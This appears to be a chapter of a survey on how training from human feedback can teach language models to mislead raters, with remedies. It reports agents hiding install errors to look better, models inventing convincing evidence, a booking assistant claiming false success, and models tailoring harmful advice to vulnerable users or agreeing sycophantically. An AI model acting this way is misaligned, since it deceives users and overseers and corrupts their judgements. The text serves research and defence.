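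Let G be the true total reward of a run, and G_obs the total that the rater expects after seeing the observations. A standard learner assumes that the rater saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a run as the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which G_obs falls short of G, or zero if it doesn't. They then define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, which in their main result is the truly optimal one:

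- **Deceptive inflation**: the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference policy, and it looks better to the rater.
- **Overjustification**: the policy has a lower average underestimation error, but it earns less true reward. It gives up something of value to make a good impression.

They prove that if standard training prefers a policy that isn't truly optimal to one that is, the preferred policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that what happens fully determines what the rater sees. The reason is simple arithmetic. For any policy,

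average G_obs = average G + average overestimation − average underestimation.

The preferred policy has a higher average G_obs and a lower average G than the optimal one. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

In one example, an agent installs software for a graphics card. It has installed the drivers, which is worth 1, and can now try to install the CUDA package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that hides error messages. A success still appears in the log, but after a failure the log looks the same as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose that hiding a failure subtracts another 5 and that the installation works half the time. The rater's suspicion is the probability they assign to a hidden failure when the log shows only the drivers.

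| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average reward | Apparent reward at 10% suspicion | Apparent reward at 60% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 0 | −5 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 1 | 5.5 | 3 |

With a trusting rater, training picks the policy that hides errors, which is called deceptive inflation. With these numbers, training picks a different policy once the rater's suspicion passes 50%. Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on this example, and the agents changed their behaviour at the predicted level of suspicion.

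A suspicious rater can also cause overjustification, where the agent makes an attempt it should have skipped. If the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. But if the rater sees a 60% chance that the agent is hiding a failure when it stops, stopping has an apparent reward of −5. Trying CUDA and logging the probable error has a higher apparent reward, −2.5, so the agent tries it.

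In the running example, suppose response A hides a fault, and 30 of its 70 supporters would have chosen B if they had noticed it. The count would then have been 40 for A and 60 for B, and the inferred reward gap between A and B would have been −0.41 instead of 0.85. With τ = 0.5 and a neutral reference policy, the standard learner makes A 5.4 times as likely as B, but with informed raters it would have made B 2.25 times as likely as A. If an earlier version of the policy had written the same response with the fault visible, learning to hide the fault would have raised A's inferred reward relative to B by 1.25 without improving the response.

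### Systems that change what people want

Lang and colleagues assume that a rater may have wrong beliefs but keeps the same values. A system that talks to people for months can also change their values. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning so that the person's reward function can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does.

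Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings over three or more steps will convert him. The system should never show him this material according to his original preferences, but always should according to his new ones. They call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under both sets of preferences.

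A developer has to make a moral judgement about which changes in preference are legitimate, because this can't be worked out from the mathematics. In Bob's case, it seems obvious that his original preferences should count. If the system were instead teaching a child the piano, and the child hated the first lesson and loved all the later ones, the numbers would be the same, but many people would side with the later preferences.

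Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a system's behaviour when preferences change, and find a serious weakness in each.

| Whose preferences count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Rewards the system for making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| The person's at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
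| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their values |
| The person's at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | May allow the system to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, counting only the next step | Some harmful influence pays off immediately |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All that the person could come to have, each of which must find the system no worse than inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

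They think that ordinary RLHF is closest to using the preferences people have at the end, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Using the preferences people have at the start can also go wrong, though it may sound safer. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

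Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system that plans only one step ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, since the first exposure lowers its reward by 100. But it does have an incentive to show people clickbait, which gets their attention now and lowers their trust in the system later. Planning further ahead removes the incentive for clickbait but creates one to convert Bob.

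### Do trained models mislead real people?

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, warned in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like* that training could produce systems that pursue what people can measure instead of what people want. A system trained on human approval might then leave people believing they are in control when they aren't. The theory above explains how this could happen, but we need experiments to find out how often it does.

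The best-known experiment with human judges is by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long stories and defend its answers, and the other to write programs. They rewarded the first using either a reward model trained on people's votes in Chatbot Arena or one trained to predict how people would judge such arguments. They rewarded the second for passing the two easiest tests, to imitate the simple tests that people tend to write.

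They then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes each, and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it had a large effect on the judges:

| Task and training reward | Increase in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
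|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 41% and 48% | 47% and 70% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 43% and 59% | 41% and 65% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31% and 46% | 30% and 48% |

After training, the model invented more convincing evidence, and its arguments were less often self-contradictory. Its wrong programs were harder to read but tended to pass the tests that judges wrote. The judges spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they didn't miss the errors through lack of effort.

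Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the training set-up caused much of this effect. In the question task, the reward model never received the story, so it could reward arguments only for sounding plausible. The policy received a version of the story cut so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, at least 86% of the questions couldn't be answered from it. The policy could therefore learn to be persuasive but not to be correct.

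Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with full stories, a newer model and a prompt that asked the model to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When they again withheld the information missing from the original but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Even then, accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so the original result may also depend on the older model.

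Chandna and colleagues' criticism is convincing for the setting they tested. They didn't repeat the study with human judges or retrain the other two models, although they found that about a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut off. Wen and colleagues' judges did accept more wrong answers after training, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to mislead people when its training gives it little chance to learn the truth. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF usually has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback.

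### Training on users' approval

Feedback from users is riskier than feedback from paid raters, because the system often has information about the user who will rate it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by a second language model.

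In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for the user, but the booking tool always returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. After training, it often said the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of travelling. In another setting, users asked a therapy chatbot to support a harmful habit and rated it well if it did. The model learned to encourage these habits within a few rounds of training.

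The most worrying result came when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encouraged their habits, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. This is consistent with the formula for the optimal policy, which is optimal for each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals who the user is, the other users' ratings have no effect on the optimal response.

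Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful advice. Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the model switched from lying about the booking to steering users away from making one, which was harder for the filter to catch.

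The study's obvious weakness is that its users weren't real. The researchers wrote the vulnerable users to be gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they chose situations in which they expected trouble. Their results show what training does if some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users do so. The researchers also point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can exploit only the weaknesses that most raters share.

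### Sycophancy

Agreeing with people is probably the most common way to exploit such a shared weakness. Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly as endorsing a user's belief when it is false. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, in which matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response raters preferred. It also describes a test of 11 models on moral conflicts. In 48% of cases, the models supported whichever side the user took.

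Shapira and colleagues work out when raters' choices will produce a reward that favours agreement. For a prompt containing a false belief, they pair each agreeing response with each correcting one and average the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the agreeing responses have the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. Raters can choose agreement most of the time and still produce a reward that favours correction. For example, they might choose the agreeing response 60% of the time on nine pairs in ten but only 1% of the time on the tenth. They would then choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds would be −0.09.

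To see how often real reward models favour agreement, they took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. With best-of-N, choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others, as the theory predicts.

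The evidence for the mechanism is good, but it doesn't settle how sycophantic models become overall after training. On most of the questions, the reward models preferred the correcting response to the agreeing one. The agreeing responses might also have been rare if the researchers hadn't instructed a model to write them. The researchers did find that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

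Most tests of sycophancy count how often a model changes its answer after the user disagrees. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* examined 13 models from before and after post-training, and argues that this count does not separate the user's influence from how firmly the model held its answer. Suppose a user's objection lowers the log-odds of a model's answer by 0.5. A model that was 55% confident will change its answer, while one that was 90% confident will keep it, although the objection influenced both equally. The paper finds that post-training changes how firmly models hold their answers much more than it changes the user's influence. Some of the disagreement about whether RLHF causes sycophancy may therefore come from how the tests measure it.

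Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy on a prompt is

τ × log(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is the smaller. If 1% of responses agree with the user and look one unit better than they are, as in the first example, the penalty is exactly 1 and their share stays at 1%. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know that the user is wrong. Detecting agreement is difficult when a response agrees only by implication, and a policy under this penalty has a reason to agree in ways that the detector misses.

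### Better-informed raters

The most direct remedy for misled raters is to give them more time or more information, such as the full log or a list of sources. This changes the result only if it helps enough of them. In the running example, 30 of the 70 people who chose A missed a fault. If a new tool helps half of them notice it, A still wins by 55 to 45, and training continues to favour it. B takes the lead only if more than 20 of the 30 notice the fault.

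This remedy assumes that raters can use the help they get to find the fault, and that the policy won't shift to faults the tool doesn't reveal, as the booking model did when the filter caught its lies. Automatic detectors may also fail to generalise. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It is almost perfect at spotting flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but it did little better than guessing on their own model's wrong programs.

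*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions can develop the same bias, and that checking whether they agree with one another won't remove it.

### Feedback on actions the policy did not choose

Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking the link between what the agent does and the feedback it gets. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it, so if a corrupt situation produces a falsely high reward, the agent gets no evidence that the reward is wrong. With "decoupled feedback", as they call it, the agent can also learn the reward of a situation without being in it. For example, someone in the kitchen might tell the robot that standing in the shower is worthless.

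The agent can provably learn the true rewards if it can observe each situation either from a place known to be safe or from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that could be corrupt. If one place could be corrupt, three are enough, because at least two will show the true reward.

Raters could judge a language-model agent's possible actions before the agent carries them out, including actions it wouldn't have chosen. In the installation example, they would see the proposed command, with its instruction to hide errors, instead of a log that omits the error. The agent's action could then no longer affect the evidence raters use to judge it.

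Outvoting corrupt sources of feedback works if errors depend on where or when the rater makes the judgement. Everitt and colleagues think that is plausible for faulty sensors, but say human mistakes probably need a different analysis. A persuasive falsehood is part of the response itself, so it will mislead people regardless of who wrote it or when they read it. If every source of feedback has the same misconception, the corrupt sources can't be outvoted.

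### Modelling what raters believe

A learner could instead keep the imperfect feedback and account for what the rater didn't see. If the rater saw only a short log, and the learner has an accurate model of that and of what the rater would conclude from it, the learner can look for the values that best explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where standard training had chosen a bad policy. The learner that modelled the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

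It failed in the other case because the feedback was ambiguous even with the rater's beliefs known exactly. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors. Suppose the rater thinks the two are equally likely and values a success at 10 either way. A learner can infer from the rater's choices only that the average is 10. The rater would make the same choices if a success were worth 20 with the command and nothing without it, and a learner that adopted those values would keep hiding errors. More comparisons of the same logs can't rule those values out.

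When there is no such ambiguity, Lang and colleagues prove that a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. Even roughly correct assumptions are still hard to make, because beliefs differ from person to person and nobody has a complete picture of a complex system. Lang and Patrick Forré later studied how to model these beliefs in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025).

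The rater's beliefs may also change as the policy does. In the installation example, a rater with 60% suspicion leads the agent to log its errors. After months of honest logs, the rater might reasonably lower their suspicion to 10%. A learner that still assumed 60% would then misinterpret the rater's choices, and one that ignored the rater's beliefs would start hiding errors again.
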